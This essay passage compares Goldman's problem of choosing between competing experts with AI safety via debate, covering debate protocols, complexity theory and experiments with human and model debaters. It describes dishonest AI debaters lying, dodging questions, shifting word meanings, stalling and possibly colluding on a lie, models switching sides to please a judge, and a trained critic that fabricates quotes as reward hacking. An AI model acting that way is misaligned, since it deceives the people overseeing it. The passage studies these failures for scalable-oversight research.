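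Other writers have sought a position between Goldman's hopes and Levy's pessimism. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* reviews the proposals of Goldman, Brewer and Ward Jones for courts that hear conflicting scientific testimony. It concludes that no criterion or set of criteria will justify a choice in every case, but that non-experts can still judge reliability in ways that vary with the kind of testimony. Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) develops a theory of rationality on which laypeople take experts' authority seriously but may still scrutinise it.

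### Two paid adversaries and a maths problem

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested whether listeners learn anything from competing experts. The participants were 324 adults taking undergraduate classes at a large public university. They answered maths problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test, choosing between two answers within 60 seconds. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone.

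For everyone else, the experimenters picked two participants before each problem to be the experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert gained 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly, and the other had the opposite incentives. With the usual 11 listeners, either expert could gain or lose up to $5.50 on a problem. The listeners knew that one expert wanted to help them and the other wanted to mislead them, but not which was which.

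The design removed most of the other cues a novice might use. The participants sat behind partitions and the listeners never heard the experts' voices, so they could not favour experts for their demeanour, as happens in the market Brewer describes. The experimenters chose new experts for each problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

In the simplest condition, each expert only named an answer. Game theory predicts that listeners should ignore both experts, because the hostile one would exploit any way of relying on their answers. On average, hearing the two answers raised the chance of a correct choice by 14 percentage points over the control group, but the confidence interval just included zero. The gain came mainly from cases in which both experts told the truth, where it was 37 points. Listeners seem to have assumed that matching answers were correct, and they were nearly always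 right, since both experts lied about the same problem only twice. When the experts contradicted each other, which is the case Goldman cares about, hearing them had no clear benefit.

The experimenters then changed the rules. In some conditions they fined an expert $15, $5 or $1 for a false answer. In others they checked the experts' answers, either always or with a 50% chance, and replaced any false answer with the true one before the listeners received it. In further conditions, the experts had up to three turns each to give reasons and respond to each other, and the listeners then read a transcript.

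*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) re-examines the same experiments to see who benefited and on which problems. It splits the participants at the median SAT maths score and counts a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table combines the main results of the two papers. The earnings are statistical estimates, and participants could actually earn at most $0.50 per problem.

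| What the listeners received | Rise in chance of a correct answer | Earnings per problem, less skilled listeners | Earnings per hard problem, all listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | n/a | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Two answers | 14 points | $0.07 | $0.13 |
| Two answers, $15 fine for lying | 56 points | $0.35 | $0.40 |
| Two answers, $1 fine for lying | 51 points | $0.28 | $0.36 |
| Two answers, always checked | 54 points | $0.26 | $0.38 |
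| Two answers, 50% chance of a check | 23 points | $0.32 | −$0.09 |
| Two answers with reasons, at no cost to the experts | 44 points | $0.27 | $0.12 |

Fines worked largely by making the experts more honest. The $15 fine raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 44 percentage points compared with the simplest condition, and the $1 fine raised it by 41, even though a successful lie could earn the hostile expert far more than a dollar. A 50% chance of a check, with no fine, had no clear effect on honesty. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, with a 50% chance of a check, listeners earned $0.43 on hard problems when the fine was $1 but only $0.14 when it was $2, and there is no obvious reason a larger fine should help less.

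Fines and checks also helped on problems that the listeners could not solve, because the listeners only had to trust the answers. But the experimenters could impose these fines and checks only because they already knew the correct answers. A town council would have to find out whether Marsh is wrong about the bridge before it could fine him for it.

Exchanging reasons helped the listeners without making the experts any more honest. The helpful expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so the listeners always faced two contradictory answers. They still did much better than the control group, and the less skilled listeners earned $0.27 a problem, compared with $0.07 when the experts gave answers alone. "Less skilled" is relative, since that group included people who had scored as high as the 87th percentile nationally.

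On hard problems, though, reasons didn't help listeners, who earned $0.12 with them and $0.13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult for most people to follow, or that the experts stopped giving reasons and accused each other of lying. Either way, the benefit of reasons seems to have come from listeners checking them for themselves, which gives direct justification rather than the indirect kind that Goldman's novice needs.

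This result is discouraging for Goldman, but the experiment didn't test dialectical superiority. Both experts had seen the correct answer, much as two copies of one AI model would have the same information, so neither could reveal superior knowledge of it by arguing better. The experts could also pick from a menu of correct and incorrect reasons, write their own, or repeat themselves. The liar was therefore in effect coached and always had something to say, so the one-sided pattern that Goldman describes had little chance to appear.

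## How AI safety via debate works

A person judging a debate between two AI systems could easily end up no better informed than the listeners were on the hard SAT problems. Irving and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement to something the judge can check.

### The game and the training

Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may be told, for example, to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

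Developers would train the debaters through self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the time. One model argues both sides, and each side gets a reward for winning. At first neither side argues well, so a slight improvement is enough to win, but each improvement also gives the model a stronger opponent. People would not have time to judge all these debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of them.

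After training, nobody has to hold a debate. The shop owner could ask whether the payroll program works and accept the model's opening answer. The hope is that the model will have stopped giving bad opening answers because they kept losing it debates in training.

Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and they may give the same answer. Experimenters often assign one of them a false answer, but only to test whether honesty wins. If an honest debater can beat any liar, a model that learns to play as well as possible will be honest. This argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Where it isn't, the same training will teach the model to lie.

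Developers have no independent measure of honesty, so they cannot reward both debaters whenever both are honest. Two debaters who shared a reward could agree on a lie.

The premise is plausible because one lie usually requires others. Irving and colleagues describe a game played at OpenAI in which two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge could not. Each debater could say anything and reveal one real pixel. If the honest debater pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then had to explain why there was no green just above or below it. The honest debater tended to win, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance.

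These were informal games about an easy question. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where judges may hold on to a mistaken view whatever the debaters say. They also worry that training could go in circles, because once both sides have become honest, the model may lose the ability to expose lies, and one side can then win for a while by lying again.

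### Narrowing a dispute

Suppose you ask two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, because it's warmer. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that might change your mind. Feeling certain is not a reason to stop, since you may have felt sure about Bali before Alice mentioned the passport.

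Irving and colleagues, who give this example, note that the debaters never list everything relevant, such as the beaches or the summer weather in Alaska. If Alice had answered Bob by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because she would have given up on Alaska. The possible debates about a question form a tree that branches at every reply, and an actual debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters choose the best replies available. You can disregard the objections to Bali that Alice didn't make only if the one she made was the strongest available.

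An arithmetic example shows more exactly how the narrowing works. There are 172 prime numbers up to 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. The judge could test all 1,024 numbers, but the rules can make this unnecessary by requiring Alice to split her total. She says there are 97 primes in the lower half of the range and 76 in the upper half. The judge checks only that 97 and 76 add up to 173. Bob knows that the upper half contains 75 primes, so he challenges Alice's figure of 76.

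Alice must now split the 76. She claims 38 primes from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024. The second figure should be 37, and Bob challenges it. Alice can choose where to put her error, but she can't remove it, because if a total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers that add up to it must also be wrong. After ten splits, the disputed range contains a single number. By then, Alice might be claiming that 1,001 is prime, and the judge can work out that it is 7 × 143.

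If Alice had said 172, she could have given a correct figure at every split, and Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of about a million numbers needs 20 splits and about a billion needs 30.

Debaters can treat a long computation in the same way. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about one step. But this fails if the computation involves chance. In a weather simulation, Alice could choose a small random disturbance at each step so that the final forecast is very improbable but every step looks plausible, which leaves Bob with no single false step to point to.

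Many arguments also don't divide as neatly as a range of numbers. A case may rest on several weak pieces of evidence that are convincing only together, and an opponent could unfairly attack any one of them for being weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They say this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

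### What a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to work out how far such a game could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists often use polynomial time as a rough standard for practical computation.

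Working alone, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If someone offers H a solution to check, it can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. A completed sudoku is a familiar example. Now let Alice make a statement x about a question q, and let Bob reply with y. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where 1 means that H decides for Alice. She needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and Bob needs only one reply that defeats it. A third turn adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for every", and so on. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debaters can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

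Perfect play in a game like Go with a limited number of turns is a problem of this kind. To find out whether the first player can force a win, Alice and Bob could play the game and let the judge count the score.

This kind of debate can't settle anything beyond PSPACE. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that a computer could find the winner by working through the possible debates one at a time. This would take a very long time but need only about enough memory for one transcript.

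The theorem assumes optimal play, in which each debater always finds the best possible statement, no matter how much computation that takes. A debate over how many primes there are among numbers of up to 200 binary digits takes only 200 splits, but the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Bob needs the correct counts too, because without them he won't know which half to challenge.

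Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a sign that a weak judge need not limit what a strong model can safely do. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano say they had hoped real debaters would have clever shortcuts instead of unlimited computation, but they conclude that this was too optimistic.

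The theorem also assumes that the judge applies H without mistakes, which people may not manage when the words are unfamiliar. Two debaters who disagree about a proof thousands of pages long might reduce the dispute to whether "the free functor is unique" follows from three statements about functors that both accept. A careful reader could see that it follows without knowing what a functor is, much as the councillor could apply the rule about cracks without having seen one. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this example, and they don't claim to know whether people can make such checks reliably.

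### How little the judge has to read

A debate can be much too long for a person to read, even if the judge could check any single step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how much of a debate the judge needs to look at. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must inspect, from the original input or from what the debaters wrote, to decide correctly.

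In their basic method, Alice writes out the entire computation behind her answer as a set of simple logical operations, called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Bob then either accepts the computation or gives the number of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the two bits going into the gate and the bit that Alice says comes out. Identifying one of m gates takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all, or about 23 for a computation with a million gates.

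Bob can do this only because Alice has already committed to every step. If she could fill in the details after seeing where he attacked, she could make that gate look right and move the mistake somewhere else.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a similar method works for everything that efficient debates can decide. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, n. They also proved that no debate can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, could end up reading any of at most about 2ᵏ different bits. If the answer may depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so k must be at least about log₂ n. Letting the judge choose at random where to look hardly lowers this minimum.

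For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number at around 20. Their result establishes only how fast the number grows, so in some cases it could be a few times higher, though still tiny compared with a million. For instance, if checking a debate took as many gates as the cube of the input's length, Bob would need about 60 bits just to identify a gate.

The shop owner shouldn't expect to settle the payroll question with 20 glances. These bits are the inputs and outputs of logical operations that anyone could check with a small table, while a claim about a payroll program takes many words and some understanding. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without that assumption and whether debates between real language models are anything like this efficient.

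### The 2018 digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six such pixels and 48.2% from four.

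In the debate, two players could see the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. It was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

In one game, the image was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest player then revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

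The liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When the experimenters dropped this rule and let the liar win if the judge picked any wrong digit, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These lower figures are the fairer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. Debate still helped, even though the liar had chosen half the pixels, but much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit.

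Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels from the pen strokes. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would want to point to the gap where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow it. An honest debater can therefore lose because the rules exclude the best evidence.

Neither player was trained to debate. A search program chose each pixel by testing 10,000 possible continuations on the judge. The experiment therefore supports the claim that honesty has an advantage when both sides play almost perfectly, at least with this judge, but it does not show whether self-play would produce such players.

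### Rules against debating tricks

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI's researchers also held debates between people. Barnes and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the puzzles well, but the judges found them confusing. The researchers wanted judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The researchers responded by adding rules, most of them aimed at a particular tactic.

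Dishonest debaters often ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. Marsh did much the same when he turned from fatigue to the cost of a diversion. Under the new rules, each debater makes a few short claims and then objects to particular claims made by the other. One disputed objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Marsh could not have changed the subject under these rules, because the debate would have narrowed to the welds.

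Under this structure, a dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together suggested something false. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack and would find nothing wrong with any of them. Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy called meta-debate, in which every round includes an extra question about which answer the claims support. Suppose Marsh says, truthfully, that the bridge passed its last inspection and that no lorry has ever damaged it. Okafor could accept both claims and use the extra question to argue that neither rules out fatigue.

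Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a debater wants to show that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The debater might count three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7. Either way the argument fails, but a debater who can change the meaning of "between" can defend whichever part the opponent attacks.

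The physics debates had the same problem, but the ambiguous words were harder to spot. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the ice and trapped air together do not, and that total determines whether the tub overflows. The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean either one, depending on which step the opponent challenged.

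The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't choose whichever meaning avoids the attack. The honest debater can then attack the step that is false on the copies' stated meaning or, if the copies give different meanings, show the judge the contradiction.

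Cross-examination thus commits a debater to its whole story in advance, as the liar in the digit experiment had to commit to a digit. In theory it also extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions, but only if the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Cross-examination is hard to test with people because nobody can copy them. Barnes and colleagues proposed giving each debater a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and then says what that statement meant.

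A dishonest debater could also stall. If the debater who picks the next subject is chosen at random, a dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano therefore make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. A debater who keeps returning to the same question loses more of their score each time, and the debate ends if neither debater is willing to give up any more.

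Another change addressed overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who was closer wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 5.3 points less when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

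The trials also revealed a failure that none of these rules fixed, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument and neither side can find the mistake in it. Later protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and Chen, 2026), have guarantees only for problems that break down into smaller ones in a sufficiently stable way.

Goldman also wanted to keep debating skill from counting, but he could exclude it only by definition, which is little help to a councillor listening to a fluent engineer who keeps changing the subject. OpenAI's rules are meant to make such skill useless by preventing debaters from dodging questions, shifting the meaning of words or stalling. They probably don't remove its advantage entirely, since some people can make a bad argument in 250 characters better than others can make a good one. The rules also let a debater ignore most of what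 the opponent says and win by showing that one claim is false, whereas Goldman's better expert has a reply to everything.

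## What a debate judge may infer from a win

Suppose the shop owner watches two copies of one AI model argue about the payroll program, and the copy defending the program wins. Because both copies are the same model, the owner can't use the councillor's reasoning to conclude that the winner knows more about payroll software. If the win is evidence that the program works, it must be for some other reason.

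### The cue and the protocol compared

Dialectical superiority is a pattern that a listener may notice in a dispute that would have happened anyway, whereas debate is a procedure that someone sets up to learn from the result.

| | Dialectical superiority | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Two people who both claim expertise | Two AI systems, often copies of one model |
| Difference in knowledge | Usually some, which the novice hopes to detect | None between copies |
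| Who chooses the sides | The experts, or whoever hires them | The debaters, or the experimenter in many tests |
| Where the rules come from | The novice takes the exchange as it comes | A designer writes them |
| What the listener checks | Who had a reply to whom | A small claim that the debaters still dispute |
| Reward for winning | Not part of the idea, though a client may pay for it | Training depends on it |

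The difference in knowledge between the two speakers matters most. Goldman's novice needs the experts to be unequal because she is trying to detect that inequality. Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. Using one model for both sides is an easy way to match them. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. The opponent could then discover a deliberate lie trivially, but would still have to convince the judge.

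Two copies of a model can still have unequal positions in a debate because one speaks last. Irving and colleagues propose having both debaters speak at once, holding a second debate in the opposite order, or giving one debater a handicap, like the 6.5 extra points the second player gets in Go. The councillor could ask for similar rules, but she usually has to judge from the meeting as it is held.

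The councillor had to consider whether somebody had coached Okafor, but a debate judge can assume that both debaters were coached, because training rewards them for whatever wins. Fluent answers are therefore no sign that a debater has unusual knowledge.

### Why equal knowledge blocks Goldman's inference

The councillor raised her confidence that Okafor was right from 0.50 to 0.60 because she inferred that he knew more than Marsh. If she then learned that the two engineers had read the same files and knew exactly the same things, her confidence should return to 0.50, unless the performance was also evidence about the bridge in some other way.

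Two copies of a model may still think of different things in a given debate. For example, the copy attacking the payroll program may notice a faulty line that the other misses. Such a difference would give Goldman's inference some force if each copy chose its side after looking at the code. But if a coin toss decides the sides, the copy that notices more is as likely to be defending a wrong answer as a right one.

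Having the debaters swap sides helps to separate the debater's effect on the result from the answer's. If the side defending the program wins whichever copy argues it, the cause is probably the program, the rules or the judge's existing opinions.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, gives a mathematical argument that debate between identical models has no advantage at all. In Young's model, K is the best score that the stronger model's answers can reach alone, and η measures the useful knowledge that only the other model has. Debate lets the two combine what they know, and the gain is

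√(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.6, the gain is about 0.008 when η is 0.1 and about 0.25 when η is 0.6. Models that have learned the same things have η = 0, so debate gains nothing over having one model rate its own answers against a set of written principles. Young concludes that using the same model on both sides, as Irving and colleagues suggest, removes the advantage of debate.

This objection would be serious if debate were meant to pool knowledge. But Young also assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly, and such a judge would not need a debate. A debate between copies might help the shop owner tell a good payroll program from a bad one, even if it never led to a better program.

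The relevant gap is between the debaters and the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) distinguishes debates where the debaters are more capable than the judge, where they have information the judge lacks, and where everyone has the same abilities and information. In the third case, debate did not work well with the models of the time without special training.

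### Inferring truth from a failed attack

The judge can instead reason from what happened to the claim:

1. A debater makes a claim, and an equally knowledgeable critic will gain by showing that it is false.
2. If the claim is false, the critic will probably find a flaw and get the judge to recognise it.
3. If the claim is true, the critic will probably fail.
4. The critic attacks the claim and fails, so the claim is probably true.

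This argument requires only that false claims are less likely than true ones to survive an attack, not that one debater knows more than the other.

Some illustrative numbers show how strong the evidence could be. Suppose the defender claims that the payroll program correctly pays people who leave mid-month, and the owner initially gives this a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that a true claim survives attack with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.2. If the claim survives, the probability that it is true becomes

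(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

A successful attack would be stronger evidence. The critic defeats 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones, so a defeated claim has only a 0.05 / 0.45 chance of being true, or about 0.11.

The starting probability matters too. If the owner initially thought only one such claim in ten was true, survival would raise the probability to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one in three. An owner who forgot this could put far too much trust in a program that survived its debate.

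The figure of 0.2 assumes a capable critic who is willing to speak and a judge who can follow the objection. For example, the critic might find and report the flaw in nine false claims out of ten, and the judge might recognise eight of those nine. Then 20% of false claims would survive. If the critic found the flaw only half the time, about 56% would survive, and surviving an attack would raise the owner's confidence to just 0.62.

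Using the same model on both sides makes it harder to keep this figure low. The critic shares the defender's blind spots, so it may accept the defender's honest mistake. Using a different model as critic might not solve the problem. Young cites Goel and colleagues, who found that leading models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A false claim may also survive when both debaters know it is false but neither can find the mistake.

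The figure of 0.9 depends on the critic rarely being able to defeat a true claim with a bad objection. If the judge accepted such objections four times in ten, only 60% of true claims would survive, and a surviving claim would have a 0.75 chance of being true. The figure could also fall if the correct reply to an objection were too long or too technical for the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives some evidence about which error is more common. The critics in its experiments could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, and most of their mistakes were endorsing wrong answers rather than inventing objections to correct ones. In that setting, the 0.2 seems more likely to be too optimistic than the 0.9. A critic required to object to every answer would probably make more false accusations.

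### When false answers are not easier to refute

Whether a critic can expose a false answer also depends on the question. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse a simplified debate in which the debaters take turns revealing facts and the judge updates correctly on each one. The debaters never lie about the facts, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them.

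A debate with too few turns can fail even if everything the debaters say is true. Suppose a bridge has 100 rivets, each equally likely to be sound or corroded, and the debaters disagree about whether the number of corroded rivets is odd or even. After they have revealed the condition of 99 rivets, the judge still has no reason to prefer either answer, so the debater who is right has no advantage until they reveal the last one.

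A critic does much better against the claim that all 100 rivets are sound, because one corroded rivet refutes it. Suppose each rivet has a 1% chance of being corroded, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the debaters reveal ten rivets and all are sound, that chance rises to 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%.

Kovařík and Carey's judge would stop there, because it considers only the facts that the debaters reveal. But a judge who knows that the critic has inspected every rivet and would have shown any corroded one can be almost certain that all 100 are sound. Nearly all of this confidence comes from the fact that the critic showed no corroded rivet.

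### What the judge checks and what the judge trusts

A judge may establish little directly. In the prime-number debate, Alice's claim that there are 173 primes up to 1,024 narrows to the claim that 1,001 is prime, and a short calculation directly justifies the judge in rejecting only that last claim.

That calculation doesn't show that Alice's original total was wrong. She could have started with the correct total of 172, then given figures that were one too high for one half and one too low for the other. The judge rejects her total because of how she would have played the game if she had started with the truth, since she could have given correct figures at every split and had every incentive to do so.

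Now suppose Alice correctly says 172, and Bob's challenges lead to her claim that 1,009 is prime. The judge can confirm this by trying the possible divisors, but has not checked the other 1,023 numbers. The judge accepts the total because Bob could have led the debate to any mistake and instead led it to a correct claim.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning absence-based inference. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* notes that many such inferences count as fallacies but some are reliable. It begins with the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic coverage, which is roughly that you can conclude something hasn't happened if your sources would have told you about it. If the local paper hasn't reported a collapse, a resident may infer that the town's bridge is still standing, but not that all its bolts are tight, because the paper wouldn't report a loose bolt. In a debate,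 the critic has to provide the coverage, which requires access to the relevant material, a motive to report mistakes and enough time.

There is a good case that the judge's justification is indirect in Goldman's sense. The judge relies on how the debaters performed and could still do so after forgetting most of the argument. The judge also has what Goldman calls R\* without sharing Alice's reasons for her total.

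But Goldman's indirect justification depends on one expert knowing more than the other. The debate judge assumes that Alice and Bob are equally expert and explains Bob's failure by supposing that Alice's total is correct, which is a claim about prime numbers rather than expertise. Yet the judge does not have direct justification either, because nobody has shown the judge why the other 1,023 numbers should be counted as they are.

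It therefore seems better to treat justification by a failed attack as a third kind. The strongest reason is that this justification responds differently to new information. If the councillor learns that both engineers know the same things, she loses the reason Goldman gives for believing the winner. For a debate judge, learning this about the debaters makes a failed attack better evidence, because the critic was in a position to notice whatever the defender noticed. Someone could still stretch "indirect" to cover both cases, but would then have to distinguish them in some other way.

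A failed attack may be more like another of Goldman's sources of evidence, agreement between experts. Goldman says that a second expert's agreement can add evidence when that expert hears the first one's reasons, considers new objections to them and finds that the objections fail. A critic in a debate also looks for objections, although it may never admit that the claim is true. A copy's agreement with the original model may be as uninformative as a follower's agreement with a guru, but if the copy is rewarded for finding mistakes, its failure to find any could be informative.

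The judge may not make even the small final check. For one pair of models, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a review of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A judge who simply repeats the critic's objection has no direct justification for any part of the verdict.

### Arguing for and against one's own beliefs

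All of this depends on truth being an advantage in an argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea, that sincerity is an advantage, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They point out that a debater may believe the false answer it defends, and so may argue as effectively as an opponent who believes the true one.

The researchers began with 300 questions that had no official correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One asked whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. Four models answered each question five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers treated each model's most common answer to a question as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's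 answer changed, leaving 145. They admit that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

Each model debated each of the others, with three turns per debater, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. In one version the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously. Both models argued both sides of every question, so neither always had the easier side, and the judge read the arguments in both orders.

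All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs, in both debate and consultancy. But skill also mattered a great deal. o3 won 80% of its simultaneous debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and because each model had argued both sides equally often, those wins reflect o3's skill as a debater rather than the quality of the answers it defended.

When the models spoke in turn instead, the judge favoured the second speaker in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. Irving and colleagues had anticipated that speaking order might matter, and here it could decide a debate regardless of which side was right.

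The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side the debater believed. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The debaters were also slightly more likely to attack their opponent in these arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing insincerely may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they do not know whether this explanation applies to AI.

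The judge's own opinions could explain why the better-rated arguments lost more often. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge and a debater both think the scientist should quit, the debater will tend to win when it argues for quitting, even if it writes a better argument for staying. Such agreement is likely on some of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role, but they did not measure those beliefs, so they cannot separate the effect of sincerity from that of agreeing with the judge.

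They nevertheless take the result on persuasiveness as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The result only weakly supports the version of that claim a supervisor needs. Questions without a correct answer can show whether models argue more persuasively for what they believe and whether a judge favours one speaking position, but not how often a judge reaches the truth or what values to use for the 0.9 and the 0.2. Even if sincerity helps a debater, a supervisor would also need to know that the model's beliefs are usually correct.

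The experiment also tested which side a model would choose. Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its prior belief and then picked a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without a description. Debaters in Irving and colleagues' scheme also choose their own answers, so a debater's choice may reflect what it expects the judge to accept. In that case, an honest critic will have to persuade the judge to give up an existing belief.

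## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Several research groups have tested debate by withholding a text from the judge. Two debaters read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it, and the judge decides who is right. The debaters may show the judge short quotations, which software marks as genuine if they match the text.

### A story only the debaters have read

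The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The later experiments used its harder questions. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got these wrong, but everyone who could read it without a time limit got them right. The experimenters keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and each debater must defend one of them.

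Fiction is useful in these experiments because the judge can't know the plot in advance. When Michael and colleagues asked judges for their opinion before a debate, the judges put the probability of either answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) explains that the judge who has not seen the story stands in for a non-expert, and the person who has read it for an expert.

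The comparison is imperfect because the judge could understand the story if given it. When a debater quotes a sentence from the story, the judge can usually follow it as well as the debater can. The town councillor would gain much less from seeing an ultrasound scan of a weld. In Goldman's terms, a statement about the plot stops being esoteric once the judge is shown the relevant page.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore call the judge "artificially" limited. They expect future AI systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity too, not just to have read more. The design also limits how long a debate can usefully last. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, pointed out that debaters who keep quoting will eventually quote the whole story, and the judge can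 then read it and ignore the arguments.

The software's check on quotations is essential, because a judge who can't see the story has no other way to catch an invented line. Without the check, a dishonest debater could make up a plot in which the wrong answer was right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a critic, trained to win, that "routinely fabricates direct quotes".

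### Two studies in which arguments did not help

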